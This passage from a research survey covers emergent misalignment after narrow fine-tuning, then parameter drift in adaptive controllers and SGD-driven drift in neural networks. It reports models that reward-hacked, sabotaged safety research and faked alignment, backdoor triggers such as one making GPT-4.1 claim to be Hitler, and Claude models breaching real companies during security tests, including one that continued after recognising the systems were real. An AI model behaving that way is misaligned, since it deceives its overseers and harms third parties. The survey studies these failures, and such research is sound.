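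This is strong evidence that the directions can carry the effect, at least in one model. It doesn't show that one can separate the broad lesson from the narrow one, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf also measured how the loss changed along these directions. It rose as the square of the distance, as it does at an ordinary minimum, and curved about seven times as sharply as along random directions. If earlier training had left the directions undetermined, the loss would barely have changed. The new data therefore pushed the model's character away from a position that earlier training had fixed.

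Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) offered a second explanation, arguing that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one and that the general solution is more stable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They looked for a run that learned the financial data at least as well as another but stayed better aligned elsewhere. On 24 questions, the largest alignment gap between such runs was 17 points out of 100. On sets of 200 or more questions, it shrank to about four points or less, so most of the apparent gain was noise. Runs with lower error on the financial data generally behaved worse elsewhere.

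This result is consistent with an easy general solution, but Zhang and colleagues varied only the step-size schedule. They acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum.

Fine-tuning may also erase some of the earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, and found that even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though the worst-rated answers caused more. It is hard to attribute the harm from good answers to a malicious character. But forgetting cannot explain everything, because Wang and colleagues got as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests and so had little safety training to forget.

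The state of the model before fine-tuning also helps predict which questions it will answer badly. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in later alignment scores from the internal activity that each question caused before fine-tuning. When the model's initial representation of a question was similar to those of the training prompts, it also changed in a similar way. This overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how closely the changes matched in a middle layer, compared with 3% for random directions, but only 26% in the last layer. The starting state cannot be the whole cause, since fine-tuning the same model on different datasets produced different profiles.

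These explanations are compatible. An existing character may explain why the general solution is easy, and forgetting may remove what had been suppressing it. Experiments have so far tested each explanation on different models and data, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

### Cheating in training and misbehaviour elsewhere

In all these experiments, someone deliberately wrote or rewarded harmful answers. A developer is more likely to cause the problem through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. The initial fault is in the reward, which reinforces cheating, but the model's behaviour where cheating earns no reward depends on how it generalises.

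MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks where they could cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the results: the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be aligned.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and included hints about how to pass anyway. In one test of misalignment, the model acted as a trading assistant and could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but stayed about as well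 aligned as models that had not cheated.

The researchers then tried to give the model the same idea beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated view of a behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from practising it.

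The size of the effect depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real programming problems scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, although it became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

### Repairs that hold in ordinary tests

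A little further training can appear to reverse emergent misalignment, but in one study this effect depended largely on the length of the training answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) initially found that forty examples of safe financial advice restored good behaviour, and that training on more bad advice afterwards did not undo it. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and bad advice could make the model misaligned again.

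Dubiński and colleagues studied repairs that succeeded in the standard tests, then changed the test questions to resemble the training data. For models trained on insecure code, they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. For models trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, they asked about making money in the maritime industry or about boredom on a fishing trip.

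| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers to questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-related questions |
| Chat data with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Chat data with 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.4% |
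| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In settings that resembled their training data, the models also behaved harmfully on subjects the data did not cover. The fish data contained poisonous recipes and nothing about money or boredom, but the model trained on it also behaved harmfully on those subjects when the conversation mentioned the sea.

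The model with g and n shows how this can happen. Mixing in ordinary questions with good answers forces g to 0, so n must rise to 1 to fit the harmful examples. The trained model is then harmless at c = 0 and fully harmful at c = 1. These mixtures therefore produce narrower solutions, which the harmful data alone did not guarantee, but the harmful behaviour is not necessarily confined to the training task.

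If the harmless data come afterwards, they again reduce g to 0 but leave n at 0.5, because no example with c above 0 corrects it. Half the problem should then remain, but the rate under the coding instruction fell to 0.4%, so ordinary chats must also have weakened most of what was specific to code. Correcting behaviour in one context can evidently carry over to another, though not completely.

The kind of harmless data mixed with the insecure code also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues mixed in secure code, and mild misalignment appeared on ordinary questions once 75% of the examples were insecure. Dubiński and colleagues mixed in chat data, and GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment on such questions even when 90% of the examples were insecure. A plausible reason is that a model can tell code from chat and learn to respond differently in each, whereas secure and insecure code answer the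 same kind of request. The two groups used different questions and graders, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Inoculation prompting can create new triggers for misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction saying that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The model appeared aligned without that instruction, but it gave misaligned answers when given harmless instructions, such as to be truth-seeking. The original model did not give misaligned answers under the same instructions.

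In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. These answers always came with an unusual formatting instruction, and the training data also included 3,000 ordinary examples. The model normally called itself ChatGPT, but with the formatting instruction it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, such as this instruction. It is inductive if the model learns the link between trigger and behaviour by generalising, without having seen that link in training.

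Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most copies trained this way hardly ever claimed to be Hitler when given only the formatting instruction, but did so almost every time when the inoculation prompt was also present. Some also claimed to be Hitler after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the inoculation prompt. Under one similar prompt, the rate of such claims ranged from 0% to 90% among copies that differed only in their random seed. So training had not determined which wordings would act as triggers, and a developer who tested only a few copies or prompts could easily have missed them.

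The side effects were smaller when the model itself had written the training answers under the inoculation prompt. In an experiment with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave 11.6% misaligned answers under the original prompt and none under harmless or opposite prompts. After training on another model's answers, the rate under the original prompt was 21.6%. A similar change did not help Qwen3-32B. All these rates come from small, artificial datasets. Dubiński and colleagues still regard the three repairs as potentially useful because they usually lower the overall rate of misbehaviour.

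### Why some lessons stay in their context

A behaviour learned under one instruction sometimes spreads anyway. OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures while a chatbot was playing a "nerdy" character, and it began to mention goblins in conversations where they were out of place. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, try to predict when this will happen. They measure the narrowness of a lesson as

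narrowness = B(training prompt) − average B(other prompts)

where B is how strongly the model shows the behaviour under a given system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. If a model mentions goblins in 100% of answers under its training prompt and 10% on average under others, the narrowness is 90 points.

Researchers have proposed that a model has a default character, which still influences its behaviour when a prompt gives it another one. If the training prompt produces a character close to the default, training changes what the two share, and the learned behaviour spreads beyond that prompt. To test this, the researchers trained 120 models on four behaviours under 15 prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Greater distance was associated with less spread of the learned behaviour, with average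 correlations between distance and narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The correlation alone is weak evidence, because unusual prompts may differ from ordinary ones in other ways. Zhao and colleagues therefore first taught one model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, using web text unrelated to the later task. This step reduced the narrowness of sycophancy later trained under the playful prompt from 26.0 points to 5.6, but reduced that of goblins only from 61.9 to 51.3. Training the model to imitate other unusual characters under the playful prompt had the same effect to a lesser degree. Closeness to the default therefore seems to be a cause of spreading, but not the only one.

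Conditional misalignment is hard to notice partly because standard tests mostly examine a model's default character, and they don't detect behaviour the model has learned only for a different character.

### Evaluations that were not closed

A model can also act on a mistaken assumption about its environment. On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests, in which a model had to find hidden information in a fictional company's network. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, had left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a breach by its own models.

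Much of this came from a difference between the assumed and actual environments. The prompts stated there was no internet access, and neither company knew otherwise. On a closed network, the same actions would have affected only fictional companies. This was a change in dynamics, because familiar actions now had consequences outside the exercise. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic as finding no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". The company said the models had carried out the test as instructed, in most cases while wrongly believing that the environment was not real.

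That belief doesn't account for the most serious incident. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a real organisation that shared its name with the fictional target. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that the model's written reasoning indicated that it recognised the systems as real, but it did not stop. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), in two of the four runs it concluded that the organisation was intentionally part of the test. A correct belief about the environment would not have prevented this mistake about permission. An internal research model did stop when it realised that it had reached a real system. The same kind of evidence led to different behaviour, so the faulty connection cannot be the only explanation.

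People had also left out several precautions that would have mattered even if the models had fully understood their situation. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden information. SC Media reports that the models ran without the safeguards that normally prevent misuse, and Reuters reports that the test environments lacked what Anthropic called standard safeguards. The earliest incident dated from April, but nobody noticed until July.

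The public accounts do not connect the incidents with narrow fine-tuning. Training on simulated exercises might have taught the models to treat any system they can reach as part of the game, but nobody has tested this. The six runs with unauthorised access also do not show how often a model would make the same mistake. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but the reports do not give the number in which it came across a real organisation and had to decide whether to continue.

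## Parameter drift in adaptive controllers

Most of the agents discussed so far had stopped learning before their conditions changed. An adaptive controller keeps learning while it runs a machine or an industrial process, which engineers call the plant. It estimates the plant's unknown parameters, updates the estimates after every measurement, and chooses each action as if the current estimates were correct. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to the 1950s, when aircraft designers needed autopilots that could retune themselves as flying conditions changed. Adaptive controllers have since steered ships and run chemical reactors and paper machines.

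Adaptive controllers usually have few parameters and simple equations, so engineers can often prove when the estimates will drift and how much damage the drift can do.

### Good control with wrong estimates

Suppose a plant's output y changes at each step according to

y(next) = 0.5·y + u

where u is the input from the controller. The controller uses the model y(next) = a·y + b·u and has to estimate a and b, whose true values are 0.5 and 1. To bring the output to a set point r, the value that the operator has chosen, it applies the input u = (r − a·y)/b.

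While the controller holds y at 1, the input is 0.5. Every pair of estimates with a + 0.5·b = 1 predicts this state perfectly. The differences appear when the operator moves the set point to 2:

| Estimates (a, b) | Prediction at y = 1, u = 0.5 | Input for set point 2 | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 1 | 5.5 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (1.1, −0.2) | 1 | −4.5 | −4 |

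Whenever the estimates fit the resting state, moving the set point by Δ at first moves the output by Δ/b. The error therefore grows without limit as the estimate of b approaches zero.

The mistake also produces the data needed to correct the estimates. If the controller starts from (0.9, 0.2) and fits each new measurement by changing its estimates as little as possible, the output goes to 6, −1.6, 1.7, 1.6 and 2.0, and the estimates end near (0.48, 1.03). But once the output rests at 2, the input is 1, and the estimates again only have to satisfy a + 0.5·b = 1. This plant's input at rest is always half its output, so every constant set point other than zero gives only this one equation for the two estimates.

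### Persistent excitation

Engineers collect the measured quantities that multiply the unknown parameters in a list φ, called the regressor. In the example, φ = (y, u). The regressor is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φ(τ)·φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ α·I, integrated from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. This means that for any direction w of length 1 in the space of parameters, the integral of (wᵀφ)² over the window is at least α. An error in any direction must therefore have some minimum effect on the data within every window. A single measurement gives information about only one direction, so the window has to contain varied situations. For a controller that works in steps, a sum replaces the integral.

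In the example, φ stays at (1, 0.5). Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 2 leaves the prediction unchanged, so the sum in that direction is zero however long the window is.

A controller can follow its set point without meeting this condition. Let θ̃ be the difference between the estimated and true parameters. Without disturbances, the prediction error is e = θ̃ᵀφ, which is zero whenever θ̃ is perpendicular to φ. Gradient descent changes the estimates at the rate −γ·e·φ, where γ sets the speed of learning, so

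d/dt ½‖θ̃‖² = −γ·e²

The estimates therefore never move further from the truth, and the total squared prediction error over all time cannot exceed ‖θ̃(0)‖²/(2γ). But as in the steering example, learning stops once the error is zero, so wrong estimates can go unnoticed.

Annaswamy and Fradkov regard the ability to work with wrong estimates as a strength, because the controller can guarantee good behaviour before it has identified the plant. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) states the standard theorem, in which the tracking error goes to zero but the parameter error is only guaranteed to stay bounded. The theorem assumes that the plant has the same form as the model and that nothing else disturbs it.

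### How a small disturbance moves the estimates

If a disturbance d adds to the measured output, the prediction error becomes e = θ̃ᵀφ − d, and

d/dt ½‖θ̃‖² = −γ·(e² + d·e)

The right-hand side can now be positive, but only when e is smaller in magnitude than d and has the opposite sign. Large errors still improve the estimates, but small ones can make them worse.

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved how far the estimates can drift. To apply his construction to the plant above, let the disturbance be d = 0.4·y − 0.8·u, which is zero at the resting state. Adding it to the true equation gives y(next) = 0.9·y + 0.2·u, so every measurement fits the wrong estimates (0.9, 0.2) exactly. As long as y and u stay within 0.01 of their resting values, the disturbance never exceeds 0.012. If they keep varying enough within that range, the estimates converge to (0.9,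 0.2). If the disturbance then ends and the operator moves the set point to 2, the output jumps to 6.

A disturbance ten times smaller has the same result if the variations are also ten times smaller, though the drift takes longer. Tsakalis showed more generally that an arbitrarily small disturbance can lead a wide class of estimators to any wrong value. The worst error depends on the parameter range the estimator allows and the size of the input signals, and it does not vanish as the disturbance shrinks.

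Such a disturbance is a worst case, because it has to match the plant's signals closely, and random noise would rarely do that. A more likely source of drift is unmodelled dynamics, the behaviour of the plant that the model leaves out. These dynamics respond to the same signals as the rest of the plant, and Tsakalis showed that they can have the same effect as the disturbance.

The plant's true parameters can also drift without the controller changing its estimates. If wear slowly moved the parameters from (0.5, 1) to (0.9, 0.2) along the line a + 0.5·b = 1, the output would stay at 1. The controller would therefore keep its estimates, which were correct before the wear but would now be wrong. If the set point then moved to 2, the controller would apply an input of 1.5 and the output would be only 1.2.

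### Drift without limit

Rohrs and colleagues (1985) showed in simulations that the parameter estimates of a standard adaptive controller could diverge. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain this as wind-up, in which the update rule adds up errors over time and a lasting disturbance keeps adding to the total.

A one-parameter example shows how this happens. A controller has to keep x at zero in a plant with dx/dt = u + v, where v is a disturbance. It applies u = k·x and updates its gain by dk/dt = −γ·x². Since x² is never negative, k can only fall. Under a constant disturbance, x settles near v/|k|, so |k| keeps growing, roughly according to

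|k|³ = 3·γ·v²·t

With γ = 1 and v = 0.1, |k| reaches 10 after about 33,000 seconds, by which time x has fallen to 0.01. If the real actuator, the device that applies the input, responds a tenth of a second late and the model ignores this delay, the system becomes unstable when |k| passes π/0.2, or about 15.7. This happens after about 129,000 seconds, or a day and a half, during which control steadily improves. Then x begins to oscillate, which makes x² larger, so k falls even faster and the controller cannot recover.

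### Bursting

In other systems, the instability generates data that temporarily correct the estimates. The output then alternates between long quiet periods and short periods of large error, a pattern called bursting.

Anderson (1985) analysed parameter drift in a plant with two unknown parameters, like the one in the set-point example. As Annaswamy and Fradkov describe, each step multiplies any deviation of the output by a factor g, which depends on the controller's estimates. While g is between −1 and 1, deviations die out. Without persistent excitation, disturbances can move the estimates until g approaches −1, and each deviation is then followed by an almost equal one in the opposite direction. The output swings widely, and the resulting varied data push the estimates back to values that make the system stable. The error then disappears, and the drift can begin again.

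Åström gives an even simpler case in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, one that needs no changing disturbance. The plant is y(next) = θ·y + c + u, but the controller's model omits the constant c. The controller computes an estimate θ̂ of θ and applies u = r − θ̂·y. At rest, the output equals the set point r and the estimate is θ + c/r, so the error in the estimate compensates for the missing constant. With θ = 1.5, r = 1 and c = 0.9, the estimate settles at 2.4 and control looks perfect.

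With Åström's update rule and learning rate for this case, the resting state is stable only when c is below about 0.95. For larger values of c, the output begins to oscillate as the estimate approaches θ + c/r. The large oscillations bring the estimate back towards 1.5, the output settles, and the estimate starts to rise again.

Tsakalis simulated bursts in a controller that applies u = θ1·r + θ2·y to a plant with dy/dt = u + d. The ideal parameters were (1, −1), which give dy/dt = r − y. For 85 time units, the reference signal r was small and the plant was subject to a disturbance d = −5·y, which never exceeded 0.5. With this disturbance, the parameters (1, 4) also gave dy/dt = r + 4·y − 5·y = r − y, and the estimates moved close to those values. When the disturbance stopped and r rose to 1, the plant followed dy/dt = r + 4·y, so the feedback drove the output away from the target. Later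 periods of large r also began with large bursts, which did not die out over the simulation.

A burst doesn't prove that estimates have been drifting for a long time, because sensor noise can also cause one. The noise enters the estimates and makes the controller's behaviour fluctuate. In Åström's simplest model, a quantity decays at a rate that fluctuates randomly around an average of 1. If the variance of the rate exceeds 2, the variance of the quantity becomes infinite. The quantity stays near zero most of the time but occasionally moves very far from it.

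### How much excitation is enough

Narendra and Annaswamy (1986) found a condition that keeps the estimates bounded despite disturbances. It applies to controllers that make the plant follow a reference model, a set of equations for the desired behaviour. In the form that Annaswamy and Fradkov give, all signals and estimates remain bounded if

ε0 > k0·v_max

Here v_max is the largest disturbance, and ε0 measures how strongly the desired signal varies in every direction within each time window. The constant k0 depends on the reference model and is 1/c for the one-state model dx/dt = −c·x + r. A constant disturbance of size v_max would by itself shift that model's state by v_max/c, so the excitation has to exceed the largest shift the disturbance could cause.

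In the example with the growing gain, the desired signal is always zero, so no disturbance is small enough to satisfy the condition. Narendra and Annaswamy also proved a partial converse. For some adaptive systems and disturbances, there is a desired signal that makes the parameter diverge to minus infinity.

The condition guarantees only that the estimates stay bounded, and they may still be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the disturbance has a fixed upper limit, but the effect of unmodelled dynamics can grow with the plant's own signals. For that harder case, Anderson and colleagues (1986) proved a local result, which holds only when the system starts near good behaviour.

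Whether parameter estimates drift depends on how fast the input varies, as well as how much. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, showed that estimates can drift despite persistent excitation, even if learning is extremely slow. An unmodelled delay shifts fast signals by a larger fraction of a cycle than slow ones. If the shift is between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle, the correction to the estimates has, on average, the wrong sign.

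With one parameter and slow learning, the estimate is stable if

Σ |φ_k|²·Re H(jω_k) > 0

where |φ_k|² is the energy of the signal at frequency ω_k, and Re H is positive at frequencies where corrections have the right sign. If H(s) = 1/(s + 1)², for example, Re H is 0.48 at frequency 0.5 and −0.12 at frequency 2. Drift therefore begins when the signal has more than four times as much energy at the higher frequency as at the lower one. Kokotovic and colleagues suggest filtering out the harmful frequencies, but designers have to know roughly which ones they are.

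### Remedies and their costs

Leakage makes every estimate decay slowly towards zero unless the data counteract the decay. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that leakage is equivalent to the penalty on large weights known in machine learning as regularisation. If the gain in the earlier example decays at 0.1% per second, it stops growing at about 2.2, far below the unstable value of 15.7. The drawback is that x stays at about 0.05 instead of continuing to shrink.

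Leakage can also spoil correct estimates. In the set-point example, the data only keep a + 0.5·b near 1, so leakage moves the estimates from the correct (0.5, 1) to about (0.8, 0.4), the point on that line closest to zero. This drift keeps the estimates bounded, but when the set point then moves to 2, the output goes to 3.5. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that bursts can occur with or without leakage.

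A dead zone stops the updates whenever the prediction error e is smaller than a threshold. If the threshold is above the largest disturbance d, the estimates can only move towards their true values, because e² + d·e is positive for every remaining update. But engineers need to know the size of the largest disturbance in advance, and the controller never corrects errors below the threshold. In Tsakalis's simulation, a threshold of 0.6 made the bursts much smaller, but the tracking error came close to 2 in the active periods, when the reference signal was 1. Dead zones also don't guarantee that the estimates move towards their true values when the plant is changing.

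Projection keeps the estimates within a range that engineers believe to contain the true values. If they knew that b lay between 0.5 and 2 in the set-point example, the first output after the move to 2 would lie between 1.5 and 3. Projection limits the size of a burst but doesn't prevent one. Tsakalis's simulated controller already used projection, but the permitted range for θ2 ran from −4 to 4, which included values that made the plant unstable. A narrower range would have helped, though one that excluded the true value could have made good control impossible.

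Tsakalis also tested a version that shrinks the range as measurements rule out parts of it. After the first burst, the data excluded most of the dangerous values, and later bursts were small. This version's tracking error went to zero whenever the disturbance was absent, unlike the error under a dead zone. However, the method needs more computation and a bound on the disturbance at every moment, and its guarantees hold only for plants whose parameters stay constant.

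Probing adds small variations to the input or set point to reveal errors in the estimates. With the estimates (0.9, 0.2), a trial move of the set point from 1 to 1.1 would send the output to 1.5. Together with the resting data, that measurement determines both parameters, so the operator could discover the problem with an output error of 0.4 instead of 4. Probing has to continue, because the estimates can drift again, and it must be strong enough to stand out from the disturbances. But too much probing disturbs the output. Feldbaum described this conflict between identifying the plant and controlling it in 1960, under the name dual control.

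### The X-15 accident

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller was not caused by parameter drift. On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up during its descent, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. Its MH-96 flight control system adjusted its gain, which set how strongly it responded to the aircraft's motion, rather than estimating the parameters of a model. It raised the gain until small oscillations appeared, and then lowered it.

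The accident board found that an electrical disturbance early in the flight had made the controls less effective and increased the pilot's workload. It attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. The aircraft turned sideways and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin but then began to oscillate in pitch, and the adaptive system failed to lower its gain as the air became denser. The oscillation grew until the aircraft broke apart.

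The board attributed the break-up, but not the original loss of control, to the adaptive system. The accident shows that a rule for adjusting a controller can fail in conditions far outside normal flight. The gain was wrong for the conditions of the descent and its effects were immediately visible, so the accident is not evidence of slow drift in an undetermined direction.

### Partial excitation

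Many plants cannot meet the full condition of persistent excitation, so some researchers have asked what a controller can still learn. Cao and colleagues define partial persistent excitation by replacing the identity matrix I with a matrix Φ that covers only some directions:

k_a·Φ ≤ ∫ φ(τ)·φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≤ k_b·Φ

where k_a and k_b are positive numbers. The lower limit guarantees information in the directions that Φ covers, and the upper limit means that there is none in the others. In the set-point example, Φ covers only the combination a + 0.5·b.

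One algorithm works out from the incoming data which directions in parameter space are excited, and therefore also which combinations of parameters the controller has no evidence about. A small prediction error does not reveal those combinations. Without noise, the estimation error in the excited directions shrinks exponentially. With noise, the estimate converges to the one that best fits past data, with recent measurements counting more.

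Cao and colleagues then let several estimators exchange their estimates of the same parameters. Each uses its own data in its excited directions and moves towards its neighbours' estimates in the others. Without noise, all of them converge to the true parameters if every direction is excited for at least one estimator and information can travel between any two. Two copies of the example plant resting at different set points would not be enough, because both determine only a + 0.5·b. A copy that regularly ran with no input would help, since its output would then depend on a alone.

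This method cannot supply information that none of the estimators has. It also treats a direction as excited even if the variation in it is very weak. In Tsakalis's construction, tiny movements and a matching disturbance made the wrong parameters fit perfectly, and those parameters, (0.9, 0.2), are still the best fit to the data.

Most of these guarantees also require the unknown parameters to enter the model linearly, and the weights in the inner layers of a neural network do not. Annaswamy and Fradkov expect a neural controller trained extensively on one plant to be highly prone to bursting if the plant's parameters then change unexpectedly. In 2021 they described guarantees for that case as an open problem.

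## Hidden change in neural networks that keep training

If a neural network keeps training after it has fitted its data, its parameters can move a long way without raising its error. The network can also become worse at learning anything new. Both can go unnoticed until the environment changes.

### A random walk at constant error

Suppose the steering agent is on a road where x1 = x2 = 1, so the correct command is 1. It trains with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step, something unrelated to steering adds a small random amount to each weight, independently and with a standard deviation of 0.001. If s is the sum w1 + w2 and D is the difference w1 − w2, then

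s(next) − 1 = 0.8·(s − 1) + noise

D(next) = D + noise

The noise in each line has a standard deviation of about 0.0014. Gradient descent removes a fifth of any error in the sum at each step, so old disturbances fade and the sum usually stays within 0.003 of its target. Nothing reduces the difference, D, so its disturbances accumulate, and after a million steps it has typically moved by about 1.4.

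The average training error is as low after a million steps as after a hundred. But D determines the output at the fork, and an agent that started with the ideal weights (1, 0) by then has about a one in four chance of turning the wrong way there. Its average squared error at the fork grows in proportion to the number of steps. Weight decay of 0.01% per step, the counterpart of leakage in adaptive controllers, would keep D bounded, but the weights would end near (0.5, 0.5) and the agent would drive roughly straight on between the branches.

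Errors in the training labels would not cause this walk, because gradient descent would still change both weights by the same amount and so would not change D. More generally, the data can never move a linear model's weights in a direction the data do not determine, so the independent noise in the example has to come from another source.

### How label noise moves a non-linear network

In a non-linear network, label noise can move the parameters among solutions that fit equally well. Suppose the steering agent has two layers and multiplies each signal twice by that signal's own adjustable number, so that w1 = u1² and w2 = u2². As in an earlier example, the second signal is three times as strong, so the weights fit the data when w1 + 3·w2 = 1. Each training label is randomly either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low.

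With half the squared error as the loss, a learning rate η and an error e, one update multiplies u1 by 1 − 2ηe and u2 by 1 − 6ηe. If an error of e is followed by one of −e, the two updates do not quite cancel:

u1 changes by the factor (1 − 2ηe)(1 + 2ηe) = 1 − 4η²e²

u2 changes by the factor (1 − 6ηe)(1 + 6ηe) = 1 − 36η²e²

Both numbers shrink, and u2 shrinks nine times as much as u1. The output is now slightly too low, so gradient descent raises both again, but it raises u2 only three times as much as u1. As a result, u1 ends a little higher than it started and u2 a little lower.

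These small changes add up. An agent that starts at the weights (0.1, 0.3) would at first follow the other car at the fork, with an output of −0.8·x1. With a learning rate of 0.05, that output passes zero after about 7,000 steps and reaches 0.9·x1, close to the correct command, after about 13,000, even though the agent meets no fork in that time.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) gives a general theory of how a network's parameters keep moving after it fits its training data, for very small learning rates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a random part of the data. When a network has more parameters than examples, the parameter settings that fit every example typically form a surface. If noise pushes the parameters off this surface, gradient descent pulls them back, so they stay at a distance of about √η, where η is the learning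 rate. These fluctuations also move the parameters slowly along the surface, where nothing pulls them back. The speed of this movement is proportional to η², so halving the learning rate means the same movement takes four times as many steps.

The kind of noise determines where the parameters go. For label noise, Li and colleagues derive

dY/dt = −(c/4)·P∇tr(H)

Here Y is the position on the surface and c is the strength of the noise. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace tr(H) is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. P keeps only the part of the slope that lies along the surface. Under this equation, the parameters move steadily towards flatter solutions, where small parameter changes raise the loss less. In the two-layer example, the trace is 4·(w1 + 9·w2), which is lowest at (1, 0) if neither weight can be negative. In the linear model,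 the trace is the same for all weights, so label noise has no effect on D.

If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the parameters wander randomly along the surface, as in the first calculation. In a non-linear network they also tend towards solutions where the product of the non-zero curvatures is smaller.

### When flatter solutions generalise better

Li and colleagues prove that label noise can greatly improve generalisation in a model with d inputs, only κ of which matter. The inputs vary independently and have similar sizes, and each weight is a difference of two squares. With label noise, a number of examples proportional to κ·ln d is enough to find the correct rule, whereas ordinary gradient descent from very large starting weights needs a number proportional to d. With 100 examples and 1,000 inputs, the expected error of ordinary gradient descent from such weights is still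 at least 90% of the error from always predicting zero.

In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) extended the theory to larger learning rates, which put more weight on the steepest curvatures. They also tested it on an image classifier, ResNet18, starting from two versions that classified every training image correctly but were only 76% and 48% accurate on test images. They continued training with a fifth of the labels randomly flipped at each step. The first version reached the accuracy of a normally trained network and the second came within one percentage point of it, while the trace of the Hessian fell.

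Ordinary SGD would have left both networks unchanged. Once a network fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero, so the next update changes nothing, whichever examples it uses. When ordinary SGD does keep moving, it does not always move toward a flatter solution. Damian and colleagues construct a case in which it cycles indefinitely.

The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment does not show how the networks would behave after a shift. In the steering example, if the designers changed the second sensor's units so that its signal was a third as strong as the first instead of three times as strong, the flattest solution would be (0, 3). An agent that began at (0.9, 0.3), turning the right way at the fork, would then slowly learn to follow the other car. If both signals were equally strong, label noise would favour neither rule. Flatness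 is therefore useful when the flattest solution follows the rule that works in the new conditions, but the training data alone cannot confirm that it does.

### Representational drift

Some weight changes during training alter how a network represents its inputs without changing its output for any input. Neuroscientists have observed something similar in the brain, called representational drift. In the piriform cortex, which processes smells, the pattern of activity for a given odour changes gradually over days, although the animal still identifies the odour consistently.

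Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) show in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* that ordinary training can cause such drift. Their linear network has one hidden layer and is trained to reproduce its input. If the first layer rotates the hidden activity and the second layer rotates it back, the output stays the same. The network receives one random example at a time from a fixed distribution, and its loss includes a penalty γ on large weights.

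The penalty prevents a perfect fit, so every example still produces a small gradient. These gradients average to zero but keep the weights moving, and the hidden activity slowly rotates at random. For n independent inputs with a standard normal distribution, the diffusion rate of one input's representation is

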